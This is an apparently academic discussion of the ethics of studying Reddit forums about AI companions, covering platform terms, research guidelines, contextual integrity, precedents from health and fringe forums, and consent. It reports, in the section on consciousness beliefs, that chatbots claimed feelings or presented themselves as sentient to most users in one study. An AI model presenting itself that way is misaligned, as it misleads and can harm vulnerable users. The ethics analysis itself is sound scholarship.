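Reddit's user agreement prohibits scraping, the automated copying of pages, without the company's consent. Software can instead collect posts through Reddit's official API, but since November 2025 new users have needed approval under the company's Responsible Builder Policy. Reddit directs academics to a separate programme for researchers. The Responsible Builder Policy forbids trying to identify users or infer sensitive characteristics such as health or sexual orientation. Read literally, it rules out labelling individual members as depressed, and it may rule out some ordinary classification of posts. Researchers should therefore describe their planned analysis when they apply. They should also keep a dated copy of the terms, because these change often.

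Many researchers get their posts from elsewhere. Do and colleagues' study of companion disruptions, the study of teenagers' overreliance and two other 2026 studies all used Arctic Shift, an independent archive of Reddit posts. In *Frictionless Love*, a study of the roles AI companions play in people's lives, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that the official API does not offer historical posts ready to download. They checked the archive against 1,000 recent posts per forum from the API and found a complete match. This supports the archive's accuracy but does not show that Reddit permits its use.

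Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, studied posts about AI in 47 mental health forums. They state that they collected all their data in accordance with Reddit's terms, but do not explain how the terms allow their use of Arctic Shift. The ethics statements in the other three studies do not mention the terms.

The terms may also affect ethics review. The HHS committee wrote that if a site's terms prohibit research use, its information should clearly count as private. If a board followed this advice, Reddit's restrictions could bring studies of an openly readable forum back under the Common Rule. That would be strange, since a company's commercial policy is weak evidence of what its users expect, but researchers should raise the possibility with their board.

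Breaking a platform's terms is not always unethical. Companies could use their terms to stop anyone from investigating their products, and some audits in the public interest may justify breaking them. The argument is weaker for companion forums on Reddit, because Reddit does not make the chatbots being investigated. Reddit licenses posts to AI companies, so posts are already shared more widely than many members probably realise. That weakens Reddit's claim to be protecting members, but it does not mean they have agreed to be studied.

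### Professional guidelines

Researchers have often compared open forums to public parks, where anyone may sit and watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* cautions that the difference between public and private is much more complex online. The HHS committee noted that even in a public place such as a park, people may reasonably object to eavesdropping. Forum posts may also remain searchable for years, unlike a conversation in a park.

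Professional bodies have tried to give researchers better guidance than this analogy. The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, published its first guidelines in 2002. It advised researchers to find out what expectations a venue creates, for instance by reading its posted policies, and treated openly public venues as needing less protection. In the 2012 version, Annette Markham and Elizabeth Buchanan gave more weight to the people involved, writing that researchers have a greater duty to protect more vulnerable communities and authors. They also warned that research on a data set can affect people even when its connection to any particular person seems remote.

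These principles conflict on a companion forum, where openness suggests a weaker duty of protection but the stigma members face suggests a stronger one. The guidelines deliberately offer no formula for settling this, leaving researchers to judge each case. Version 3.0, which the association adopted in 2019, guides researchers through each stage of a project, from design to publication and beyond. This approach suits forum studies because the risk rises once researchers move from counting topics to choosing quotations.

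Psychologists in the UK have guidelines from the British Psychological Society, which revised its *Ethics Guidelines for Internet-mediated Research* in 2021. The society's broader code of research ethics allows observation without consent only where people would expect strangers to observe them. The internet guidelines acknowledge that these expectations are often unclear online and advise researchers, in doubtful cases, to consider the damage undisclosed observation could do before deciding whether they need consent. Both societies wrote their guidelines before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers have to work out for themselves how the principles apply to AI companions.

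### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains how people can have a claim to privacy over something they said in public. In her theory, the norms of the setting where people shared information continue to apply to it. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. If the employer finds out, the patient has lost privacy, even though the specialist learned the same fact without violating it.

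Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or an exchange of help. Changing any of these can break the norms of the original setting.

Suppose a member of a companion forum writes that her AI partner helped her through a depressive episode. She is both the sender and the subject, and the information concerns her health and love life. She is writing mainly for other members, though she may know that strangers can read her post. The principle is mutual support. She and other members share their stories, and moderators remove anyone who mocks her. If a researcher quotes her in a paper about chatbot dependence, the information is the same, but the recipients now include journalists, clinicians and possibly her sister. The principle also changes, because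 her story is now used as evidence and nobody owes her support in return. A study that only counts posts mentioning depression changes much less, since nobody outside the forum receives her story.

Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a reason for concern but not a final verdict. Researchers should ask whose interests the new flow of information serves, whom it harms, and whether it supports or undermines the purpose of the original setting. A study that shows companies how to retire a chatbot with less distress to its users could serve the members of a support forum well, while a collection of their strangest posts would drive them away.

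The theory is less helpful when people in a community disagree about its norms. Moderators may welcome researchers while members object, or the reverse, and a newcomer may not know the forum has norms about outsiders. Researchers can read the posted rules, but they also need evidence of what users expect, because those expectations bear directly on consent.

### Whether public forums carry any privacy expectations

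Pataranutaporn and colleagues took a simpler view in their study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They wrote that Reddit is a public forum whose users understand that others can see their posts, that pseudonyms protect users' real identities, and that public subreddits "carry no privacy expectations". They acknowledged that users may not anticipate academic study, but responded that their approach was non-judgmental and aimed to benefit the community. They wanted to understand and destigmatise AI companionship rather than treat it as a disorder.

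There are good reasons for this position. US research rules largely support it, and members who want a closed group can find or create one. If researchers needed permission from every author, they could hardly study a forum this large, and the public would learn about its members mostly from journalists and people who mock them. The study also gave readers a more balanced picture of the forum than most outsiders had.

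But the claim about expectations is too strong. Under the guidelines of both the Association of Internet Researchers and the British Psychological Society, visibility is one consideration among several. Pataranutaporn and colleagues themselves report that the forum describes itself as restricted and has rules that protect members' privacy. They also suggest that pseudonymity lets members share intimate details without fear of judgment. People who speak freely for that reason do expect that nobody will connect their posts with them.

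The researchers also state that they followed the American Psychological Association's (APA) ethical guidelines for internet-mediated research, without naming a document. The APA's general ethics code allows observation in natural settings without consent, provided that the researchers protect confidentiality and that disclosure would not put people at risk of, for example, damage to their reputation or employability. Disclosure would put members at risk if they hide their relationships because of stigma, as the researchers say many do. The justification therefore depends on how well the researchers prevent disclosure, and using pseudonyms only partly prevents it.

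Good intentions do not make exposure less likely, because a search engine will find a quoted confession as easily in a sympathetic paper as in a hostile one. An ethics board should weigh the aim of reducing stigma as a benefit against the risks, but that aim does not replace protecting the people quoted. The researchers could have argued more modestly that the law did not require consent, that members knew strangers could read their posts, and that the study's benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

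### How recent studies justify themselves

*Studying Reddit* (Proferes, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 727 studies that used Reddit data and were published between 2010 and 2020. Fewer than one in five mentioned review by an ethics board, and readers cannot tell whether the rest were reviewed. *Remember the Human* (2024), by some of the same researchers, reviews the ethical considerations that Reddit researchers discuss.

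The four 2026 studies that used Arctic Shift all include an ethics statement, though four papers are too few to show how common such statements have become. The statements show how differently researchers reason about very similar material.

| Study | Formal review, according to the ethics statement | Position on public availability | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* | Institution decided it was not human subjects research | Does not remove concerns about expectations, consent or reuse | Paraphrased quotations, no usernames or links |
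| Do and colleagues | Not required under national guidelines | Does not fully resolve the concern | Daily figures for whole forums, no account details |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Not mentioned | Presented as a limit on what they collected | No collection of personal identifiers |
| Aghakhani and Rezapour | Not mentioned | Stated alongside compliance with Reddit's terms | Paraphrased examples, no release of post text |

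*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had the clearest official permission to proceed but did not rely on that alone. It treated all its data as sensitive because the collection might include minors and contained disclosures about sexuality, self-harm and suicide. It also left forum names out of the results, which makes paraphrased passages harder to trace to their source.

Of the four teams, only Do and colleagues raised the objection that studying distress in places never meant for research might draw outside attention to conversations between peers. They defended the study on the grounds that their results point to a real and neglected risk to users, that nobody had a way of assessing such risks before a company changes its product, and that their aim was protective. This is a stronger argument than an appeal to public access, because critics can check whether the benefits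 are real and whether the study needed this material to achieve them. Reporting only forum-level figures also keeps the risk to any one member low. The team was led from Finland, where the GDPR applies, but the ethics statement does not mention it. The researchers may have dealt with it elsewhere, since papers seldom include data protection paperwork.

Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not collect, infer or process personal identifiers or sensitive user attributes, which is harder to accept. Their description of the data lists each post's text, time and popularity score but no username, which supports the part about identifiers. However, they used a language model to extract harms and signs of behavioural addiction from posts about romantic partners, therapists and soulmates. They stress that these are not clinical diagnoses and report the results by type of companion, not by person.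 Even so, a post in which someone describes being unable to stop using a chatbot contains sensitive information about its author, even if the researchers don't keep the author's name. This matters more because they plan to release the posts as a data set.

Aghakhani and Rezapour focus more on what could go wrong afterwards than on whether they are allowed to use the posts. They did not try to identify, profile or contact anyone, and they warn that others could misuse their findings to promote AI as a substitute for professional care.

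Readers could judge such statements more easily if researchers were specific. From "the data were public" alone, a reader can't tell whether a board looked at the project, which exemption it applied, or whether the researchers had Reddit's permission. Researchers can state all of this in a few sentences, along with which country's data protection law applies and why the study needed posts from this particular forum. Independent investigators can publish the same information, and they have more to gain from doing so because they have no board to vouch for them.

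## Learning from studies of health and fringe forums

Researchers can justify a study of a companion forum by comparing the forum with kinds already studied. If its members resemble patients in a support group, researchers' main concern is to avoid disturbing them. If they resemble extremists, researchers may have good reason to stay hidden and to publish findings that members will resent. Companion forums partly fit both comparisons, because members console one another about illness and loss, and some hold beliefs that outsiders consider false or dangerous.

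Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick (2018), in *From “a Fair Game” to “a Form of Covert Research”*, found that members of UK ethics committees disagreed widely about the risks of social media research and the need for consent.

### Patient support groups

By the mid-1990s, American universities were approving studies of public online messages with little or no ethics review, and the people who wrote them often did not know about the research. In a 1996 article, King warned that the way researchers reported their results could psychologically harm members of the online groups they studied. One study he cited, of online self-help groups for survivors of sexual abuse, changed members' names but printed the groups' names and the dates and times of messages, which could help a reader find the originals. Research could also harm members without anyone identifying them. King described a support-group member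 who felt put on display after learning about research in the group and no longer intended to confide in it.

King proposed judging a group by how accessible it is and by how private its members believe it to be. According to *I Always Vet Things*, a study of privacy on health discussion boards, he thought researchers could use publicly available messages without permission if they met certain conditions, such as removing every reference to the group's name and type. That condition is hard to meet in research on AI companions, because a paper about people in love with chatbots has to mention what kind of forum they use, and there are so few such forums that readers may be able to guess which one it was.

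Eysenbach and Till (2001), in *Ethical issues in qualitative research on internet communities*, advised researchers to estimate how private a forum seems to its members by checking whether people have to register for access, how many people use the forum, and what its rules and purpose imply. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI these criteria conflict, much as the US tests do, and Eysenbach and Till gave no formula for combining them. Size is probably the weakest guide of the three, because a member may write for the dozen people who usually reply to her, however many others are reading.

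Later health researchers have disagreed about whether to announce themselves. For *‘In my experience …’*, a study of mental health forums, researchers worked with moderators to post a notice on one forum, invited questions by email, and let users ask for their posts to be removed. For *How a moderated online discussion forum facilitates support for young people*, researchers got permission from the charity that ran an eating-disorder forum and advertised the study on its website and Twitter feed. *A qualitative exploration of internet forum discussions surrounding female sexual function* studied people with Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease. The researchers decided that seeking consent would be harmful because they feared an announcement would drive members away from an important source of support.

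That fear is reasonable, and Hudson and Bruckman (2004) met considerable hostility when they announced themselves in chatrooms. But the argument is also convenient for researchers, because it saves them the work of asking. A team that relies on it should have some evidence about the forum it is studying, such as a moderator's opinion or members' reactions to an earlier study.

### Posing as a member of pro-anorexia sites

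Pro-anorexia sites bring together people who have eating disorders and often do not want to recover. The clinical psychologist Sarah Brotsky studied them by posing as someone with an eating disorder. According to Eating Disorders Review's *The Internet* (2007), a report of a talk she gave, she looked at about 30 chatroom sites and joined 24 sites. Members of one site voted to reject her application.

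Brotsky also posted a questionnaire under her assumed identity, asking whether members considered their condition a lifestyle or a disorder. Of the 232 people who answered, 131 called it a disorder. The respondents were self-selected, but the result contradicts the common view that everyone on these sites celebrates anorexia. Brotsky found a lot of warmth and support, along with tips for losing weight quickly. When she told members she was leaving to get treatment, they congratulated her.

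Brotsky and the psychologist David Giles published the study in 2007. They argued that members would almost certainly have refused access to a researcher who was open about the study. They also cited the seriousness of the accusation that the sites encouraged self-starvation, and the possible benefit for clinicians. These are substantial reasons. Many clinicians knew little about the sites, and some of their patients were using them.

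The study nevertheless involved much more than reading without permission. Members, some of whom were probably ill themselves, encouraged a person who did not exist. Brotsky told them another false story when she announced that she was leaving for treatment, although the usual rule is to explain a deception to participants as soon as possible. *Report offers guidance in protecting subject privacy* mentions posing as a member in its warning about unethical online investigations. Researchers could also learn about these communities without deception. Fox (2005) drew on interviews with participants in another pro-anorexia forum, although people who agree to an interview may differ from those who would refuse.

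The same temptation exists on companion forums that vet people before letting them comment. A researcher could invent an AI partner and a history of loneliness to gain entry. Members would spend time comforting a fictional person, and if they found out, they would have reason to distrust honest newcomers.

### Forums that researchers consider dangerous

Studies of fringe forums usually start from the danger members pose to others. In *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum*, Yoder, Perry and colleagues (2023) analysed 6.2 million public comments from a forum for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Incel communities have links to mass killings in California in 2014 and Toronto in 2018. The researchers took an explicitly utilitarian position, judging that the need to understand a potentially dangerous group outweighed the possible harm to its members.

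*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) is a study of Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harass people, including transgender and autistic people. Some of the targets have killed themselves. The researchers examined 10.1 million posts to find out whether technology companies had succeeded in suppressing the forum in 2022. They considered it impractical to ask thousands of users for consent and noted that research on extremists can provoke retaliation. They named the forum because the campaign against it was so well known that a pseudonym would not have hidden its identity.

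*Reading In-Between the Lines* (2020), a study of the commenting service Dissenter, similarly argues that racist and hateful communities threaten society more than the study could harm users, and that designing countermeasures requires understanding these communities. The researchers' ethics board found that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public posts.

Researchers can claim a public interest in almost any study of an unpopular group, but that doesn't make the study necessary. The benefits are often real but modest. Yoder and colleagues found that almost 30% of the forum's references to identity groups used its own slang, which should help people who build hate-speech detectors. A modest benefit like this can justify counting words across millions of posts, but not publishing one man's confession under his username.

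Yoder and colleagues left out usernames and paraphrased posts. Vu and colleagues reported only group behaviour and did not collect posts from behind a login. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), which studied forums where people create fake sexual images of others without consent, omitted usernames, paraphrased every quoted post, and checked that a search would not find the original. Research on fringe forums therefore does not justify quoting companion users freely. These researchers gave more protection to people who make abusive images than some writers give to people who are grieving for a chatbot.

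### Researchers as targets

The communication scholar Adrienne Massanari made an influential argument for covert methods in 2018. As Vaughan explains it in *Lurking with the Radical Right*, asking far-right users for consent makes a researcher highly visible to people who may be hostile. Research ethics traditionally assumes that researchers have more power than the people they study, but Massanari argued that this balance often reverses with extremist communities, because they can organise mass harassment of a single academic. She favoured more acceptance of covert research and suggested that vulnerable scholars might publish anonymously.

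Later evidence supports her concern. For *Researching the Far Right Safely in Academia*, Vaughan (2025) interviewed 21 researchers of the far right and the manosphere, a group of anti-feminist online communities. Most expected to suffer harm at some point. Vaughan also cites a 2023 study in which more than two-thirds of the extremism and terrorism researchers interviewed had already experienced harm. People with bad experiences may be more willing to give interviews, so that figure is not a reliable rate for the whole field. In this research, harm includes both outside attacks and the distress of reading violent material. The *Risky Research Guide 2025* from the Association of Internet Researchers says that risks are greater for scholars who belong to marginalised groups or have insecure jobs.

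Massanari's argument holds only when there is a credible threat of retaliation. It supports reading a hostile forum quietly and hiding the researcher's name, but it does not justify deceiving members with an invented persona. Anonymous publication also prevents people who believe a study has wronged them from complaining to its author. An ethics board or publisher that knows the author's identity can receive complaints instead.

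Companion forums have no known record of organised campaigns against researchers, and their members are more often the targets of ridicule. Researchers are more likely to be distressed by what they read than targeted by members. Those who spend weeks on posts about suicide and bereavement can adopt some of the precautions used by researchers who study fringe forums, such as taking regular breaks and avoiding images the study does not need.

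### A forum where members say their chatbots are conscious

Suppose an investigator wants to study a forum where members say their chatbots are conscious. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about companionship were 3.5 times as likely as the average post to discuss AI consciousness or sentience, while posts about using ChatGPT for therapy were less than half as likely. The belief also appears in serious cases of harm. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people selected because they reported harm, and all 19 had treated the chatbot as sentient.

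The two precedents would lead the investigator to treat the forum differently:

| Decision | Health precedent | Fringe precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Consult moderators, post a notice and offer to remove posts, unless the notice itself would harm members | Read public posts without announcing the study, and consider withholding the researchers' names |
| Quotation | Paraphrase, and leave out the forum's name where possible | Paraphrase or report only totals, but name a forum that is already notorious |
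| Tone | Explain what the belief means to members and what support they receive | Treat the belief as a possible threat and avoid spreading it |

Studies of health forums and studies of fringe forums differ least in how they quote members and most in tone. A member might write that her chatbot became conscious soon after her divorce and that talking to it gets her through the evenings. A researcher following the health studies might report that some members connected the chatbot's awakening with recovery from a loss. A researcher following the fringe studies might report that members recruit lonely people into a belief system. Neither researcher identifies her, but the second accuses her of recruiting people, which her post does not show.

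Press coverage often favours the comparison with fringe forums. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes a loose movement around supposedly awakened chatbots as a cult, and suggests that people already prone to mental illness or conspiracy theories may be among those who join. The belief that chatbots are conscious is far more widespread than any such movement. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites surveys in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT. Most experts think that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive, and it is unclear when believing otherwise is delusional. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, the biologist Richard Dawkins, a famous sceptic, declared Claude conscious after three days of conversation with it. Believing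 that a chatbot is conscious is therefore poor evidence that someone belongs to a dangerous group.

Members' belief that a chatbot is conscious often comes partly from the chatbot itself. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot had claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient to 18 of the 19 users. This differs from incel forums, where members may persuade one another that women are inferior, because a companion user may have got the idea that the chatbot is conscious from a commercial product. Researchers can use simulated users to test how readily a product makes such claims, without studying the forum.

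### When the fringe model is justified

Health researchers sometimes avoid disclosure for the sake of members. More controversially, the fringe model allows researchers to accept harm to members for the sake of other people. Researchers who follow it should therefore have evidence that people on the forum threaten others, for example by organising harassment or planning violence, and not just that they hold strange beliefs. Segers, Gelashvili and Gagnon, in *Intersectionality and Care Ethics in Researching the Far Right*, use the term "distasteful populations" for groups whose ideas or way of life researchers generally do not share. Researchers can easily mistake their own distaste for evidence that a group is dangerous.

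The investigator should also be able to explain what would go wrong if members knew about the study. A history of attacks on researchers or a likelihood that members would destroy evidence of abuse would be a good reason for secrecy, but embarrassment at having to ask would not. Finally, the same evidence must be unavailable from willing participants. People who believe a chatbot harmed them can already volunteer their transcripts to SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study by Moore and colleagues.

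A forum where members only say that their chatbots are conscious does not meet these conditions. But if a few members began publishing the home addresses of employees at a company that had retired their chatbot, an investigator could reasonably record those threads without notifying members, and should report credible threats to the police. The exception would cover the people organising the harassment for as long as the threat lasted. It would not extend to unrelated threads on the same forum, such as one about grief.

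Danger to a community's own members is harder to classify. If members encourage one another to stop taking medication because a chatbot advised it, the harm is serious, but the people at risk are also the people being studied. The pro-anorexia sites are a closer comparison than Kiwi Farms. A researcher can publish critical findings about the advice and alert the moderators while still protecting the people who followed it.

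### How stigma and sympathy can distort research

Treating a stigmatised group as dangerous can harm it even when every member stays anonymous. Shilton (2021) points out in *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research* that negative findings, or the scrutiny they attract, can damage a community and make it harder for members to keep taking part. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of links between an internet marketing forum and cybercrime, acknowledges that such research can wrongly label ordinary users as criminals and draw police attention to them. Companion users face less risk from the police, but a label such as "cult" could affect how a doctor, an employer or a family court treats them.

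The label can also deprive people of a place to talk. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators of one forum had quietly banned more than 100 people they considered deluded, and described them with open contempt. Moderators are entitled to keep a discussion on topic, but someone who loses access to a sceptical forum may spend more time with the chatbot, or with people who never question it.

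Supporters of a tougher approach can reply that sympathy hides harm. *Academic Compromise in the Social Scientific Study of Alternative Religions* describes a study of a new religious group in which most of the researchers could stay for only a few days, during the group's annual festival. The group liked the resulting book enough to use it for publicity. A chatbot company could use a sympathetic study of a companion forum in the same way, which would make it harder for people harmed by its product to persuade anyone. Brotsky's findings also support the reply, since a report that mentioned only the kindness on pro-anorexia sites would have left out the advice on starving.

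Both problems can start with how researchers choose posts. *Involuntary Celibacy*, a review of research on incels, warns that selecting popular threads risks capturing the most inflammatory ones, partly because some users write provocative posts to get a reaction. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the same method favours happy stories. Sampling by popularity may therefore make an incel forum seem more menacing than it usually is, and a companion forum seem happier. A random sample of posts would reduce this bias.

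Researchers can report harm without contempt. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* describes a useful model of tone, a guide that AI consciousness researchers wrote for people who believe their own chatbot is conscious. The researchers say that today's AIs are probably not conscious, acknowledge that nobody can be certain, and explain why chatbots are so good at appearing conscious. A forum study can be equally direct about harm. If a chatbot encouraged a member to stop sleeping, the report should describe what the chatbot did and how the member suffered, and give the evidence connecting the two, without ridiculing her belief.

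## Deciding whom to ask for consent

Members of a forum may not want to be described, even fairly. Researchers can give members a say by posting a notice, asking the moderators, or writing to some or all of them. All of these take effort and may disturb people, and some change what the study finds.

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research, based on an adequate understanding of what it involves. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* explains that the Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people what matters, people must be able to understand it, and nobody may put unjustified pressure on them. Under the older Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, everyone who runs an experiment is personally responsible for the quality of consent and cannot pass that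 duty to someone else. Participants can also withdraw their consent later.

Accepting Reddit's terms is not informed consent. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined the terms of 13 major platforms and found them long, difficult and often vague, particularly about how companies keep and share data. Users accept everything at once and can withdraw only by leaving. *Contextual Consent* (2017) objects to the argument that anyone who leaves posts unprotected has consented by default, because this rule would include the people who understand the internet least and those who overshared by mistake.

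An ethics board can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would not be practicable without the waiver. Under the current Common Rule, researchers who want to use identifiable private information must also show that they could not practicably do the study with the identities removed. Where appropriate, they should tell participants about the study afterwards. Unlike a legal exemption, a waiver requires the board to consider whether it is fair not to ask for consent.

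Researchers sometimes treat "impracticable" as meaning "inconvenient". The University of Zurich team that covertly posted AI-written comments on Reddit argued that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to go ahead. Trott replies that if researchers can't do an experiment with consent, it doesn't follow that the experiment is worth doing. The team also falsely told its language model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

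### What users know and want

In the best-known survey on this question, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes questioned 368 Twitter users in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Their 2018 paper concentrates on the 268 who mainly used public accounts. About 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission. But 53% said they would agree if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 33% said it would depend, and 14% said they would refuse. Many people apparently want researchers to ask even though they would probably say yes.

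The respondents also distinguished between kinds of research. If researchers analysed their tweet among millions of others, 21% would feel uncomfortable, compared with 47% if it was one of a few dozen. If researchers quoted the tweet anonymously, 26% would feel uncomfortable, compared with 56% if the quote included their username. These answers support treating a study that counts topics across many posts differently from one that reads a few posts closely.

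Reddit users gave broadly similar answers in a later survey by Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, *When research is the context* (2023), which covered 403 American users in September 2020. Each person rated 35 short scenarios that varied who was collecting the data, what they collected, why, and whether users would know. Consent had the largest effect. Compared with telling users afterwards, asking first lowered concern by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, while never telling them raised it by about 4.5. Respondents were more concerned about researchers using their direct messages or entire comment history than about posts from throwaway accounts, which people often create to discuss sensitive topics. These differences are modest, and average concern was still 56 when researchers asked first, so many users would remain uneasy even if asked for consent.

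Neither survey was specifically about companion forums, and people who answer surveys for money may be more comfortable with research than people who avoid it. Fiesler and Proferes set aside 100 respondents who mainly used protected accounts, and those respondents viewed research less favourably. *#BeSeen*, a UK study of young people's views on sharing self-harm imagery, covers a subject closer in sensitivity to what people discuss on companion forums. Most responses were positive about sharing posts for research, but most participants stressed that being able to consent was important.

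### Going ahead without asking

Researchers who don't ask for consent usually argue that there are too many people to ask. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of users who reported a bipolar disorder diagnosis, notes that researchers often can't feasibly ask hundreds or thousands of people afterwards, and that guidelines accept this if the study protects users' anonymity. Asking can also do harm. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of young people's use of AI companions, had approval from an ethics board and did not seek consent, partly because doing so would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures.

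But people who never hear about a study cannot refuse to take part, and some will find out later. *COVID-19 spreads round the planet, and so do paranoid thoughts* studied a subreddit for people who say they experience psychosis. The researchers acknowledged that members might feel distressed that their posts were analyzed without consent, but hoped the study's practical value outweighed the harm. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) describes the retraction of a study of r/schizophrenia that had drawn complaints from the subreddit about consent and anonymity.

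Researchers also often overestimate how far a study's scale justifies not asking for consent. A team that counts topics in 10,000 posts can't reasonably write to every author, but it could write to the dozen it wants to quote.

Researchers who don't ask members for consent can still consult people in a similar position. *Using Natural Language Processing Methods to Build the Hypersexuality in Bipolar Reddit Corpus* drew on a panel of advisers with lived experience early in the design, and some of its co-authors were lived experience researchers. Advisers cannot consent for anyone else, but they can point out what they would find intrusive. For a study of a companion forum, a few people with AI companions who belong to other communities could do this without drawing attention to the forum.

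### Announcing the study

A public notice with a way to opt out gives members some choice without requiring each of them to reply. The main experimental evidence on notices comes from Hudson and Bruckman's *Go Away* (2004). In March 2003 the researchers entered 525 ICQ chatrooms as "Chat Study". After a minute they posted one of three messages or nothing, chosen at random, and they stayed for five more minutes unless someone removed them. They analysed the 137 rooms that had a moderator and an active conversation.

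| What the researchers posted | Chatrooms | Share that removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 29% |
| A notice that they were recording | 34 | 56% |
| The notice, with an offer to opt out | 36 | 72% |
| A request to opt in | 39 | 62% |

Posting any of the three messages made moderators much more likely to remove the researchers, but the differences between the messages were not statistically significant. Only 4 of the 766 people who could have opted in did so, and only 2 of the 443 who could have opted out did, although moderators removed the researchers from most of the opt-out rooms. A researcher who treated not opting out as consent would have counted 441 people as willing participants, including some who had responded with insults.

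Hudson and Bruckman concluded that obtaining consent in existing chatrooms is impracticable and that a waiver is usually appropriate. This conclusion applies only partly to companion forums. A message in a live chatroom interrupts everyone, and 13 of the 77 removals came with a complaint about spam or advertising, compared with 10 that came with an explicit objection to being studied. A notice at the top of a forum can stay there for weeks without interrupting anyone. A single moderator could also remove the researchers, so the percentages do not show how many members objected. The researchers deliberately avoided emotional support groups, so nobody can tell from their results how such a group would have reacted.

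Their finding about group size may apply more directly. The likelihood that researchers were removed from a chatroom halved for every 13 additional people in it, which suggests that people regard a small group as more private. Members of a companion forum with a few hundred posts may therefore mind an unannounced observer more than members of r/CharacterAI would.

People refuse much more often when they cannot overlook the choice. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI tool for small businesses, users saw options to join the research, decline or learn more, and could use the whole tool either way. Of the 48 users, 18 declined. Researchers should therefore judge an opt-out by whether members saw it and could use it easily, not by how few refused. On a forum, the notice should state who is doing the study, which posts it covers and how long members have to object. Members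 should be able to object by private message without giving a reason. Researchers will need to keep a list of usernames to exclude, store it separately and delete it when they no longer need it.

### Asking moderators and the community

Moderators are gatekeepers who control access to a forum but cannot consent for its members. They know its rules and recent quarrels, and can warn a researcher if, for example, a recent model change has left members distraught. They can also make a recruitment notice credible. For *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, researchers asked moderators for permission to post a notice and said they intended to share the findings. Several moderators took an interest.

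Moderators' permission has limits. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) treats group consent as one layer of protection that does not replace researchers' own responsibility, and calls for public notice and an easy way to opt out as well. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI could tell a researcher how members usually react to outsiders, but they could not consent on a member's behalf to publishing her account of a breakdown.

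*Experiments in Informed Consent on a Fandom Discord Server* (Margheim, 2026) describes an attempt to get consent from a whole community. The server, on the chat platform Discord, had about 125 members who wrote fan fiction about a television series. Margheim first got signed consent from the administrators, who then created a channel that was initially the only part of the server Margheim could see. Members could read the plan and ask questions there before they voted unanimously to let the study go ahead. Margheim then contacted each new member privately, used a display name that included "researcher", and offered members the finished work to read and challenge.

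Margheim acknowledges that the method had flaws. The poll did not show who had voted, so Margheim could not match votes to the people posting, and no member individually confirmed that they agreed to be observed. Margheim had also not decided in advance how many votes against would stop the project. A majority vote could have overridden a few frightened members, but requiring unanimity would have let one person block a study that everyone else wanted.

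Margheim used the method only on Discord, and discusses Reddit and Tumblr for comparison. On Reddit, the Zurich team told the moderators about its experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators said they would have refused. On Tumblr, a researcher who surveyed fans of an animated series in 2019 received death threats within days. She thought seeking consent had exposed her by making her professional details easy to spread. She could not have sought wider approval, because Tumblr fandom had no moderators or central meeting place. Companion forums do have moderators, but the membership changes constantly, so a vote by members would soon be out of date.

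Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, made a similar arrangement with seven UK mental health forums, whose hosts signed agreements to act as equal partners and could influence the design. The hosts shared posts only if these were public or users had freely agreed to research when they signed up. The researchers counted that agreement as free only if people could refuse and still use the forum. The same condition matters for companion apps, because someone who must accept research to keep access to a companion has little choice.

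Moderators may also refuse, sometimes because of earlier research. One group leader turned away a student before she could describe her project, because a previous researcher had left members feeling that their privacy had been violated. After a refusal, a researcher should normally not join, post or recruit on the forum, but the refusal doesn't automatically rule out counting posts that anyone can read, if the risk is low. This applies particularly when the question is whether a product harms its users. In that case, moderators may want to protect the forum's reputation, while members who were harmed may benefit from the answer.

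### Asking the people whose words appear

Researchers can often count posts without individual consent and ask for it only from the people they want to quote. Those people are the most at risk of exposure, and even one investigator can manage a dozen requests. Asking also gives them a chance to correct a misreading.

Asking for consent to quote a post can itself cause trouble. The author may learn from the message that a stranger has been reading her posts, and a notification on a shared phone could reveal a relationship she has kept from her family. The message should come from an account that identifies the researcher, say nothing intimate in the subject line or opening words, and ask whether she wants to hear more. If she does, the researcher should show her the exact passage and its place in the draft, and explain that readers could use the quotation to find her other posts. Otherwise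 she may agree to be quoted without understanding how it could expose her. The researcher should treat no reply as a refusal, and repeated reminders can pressure her to agree.

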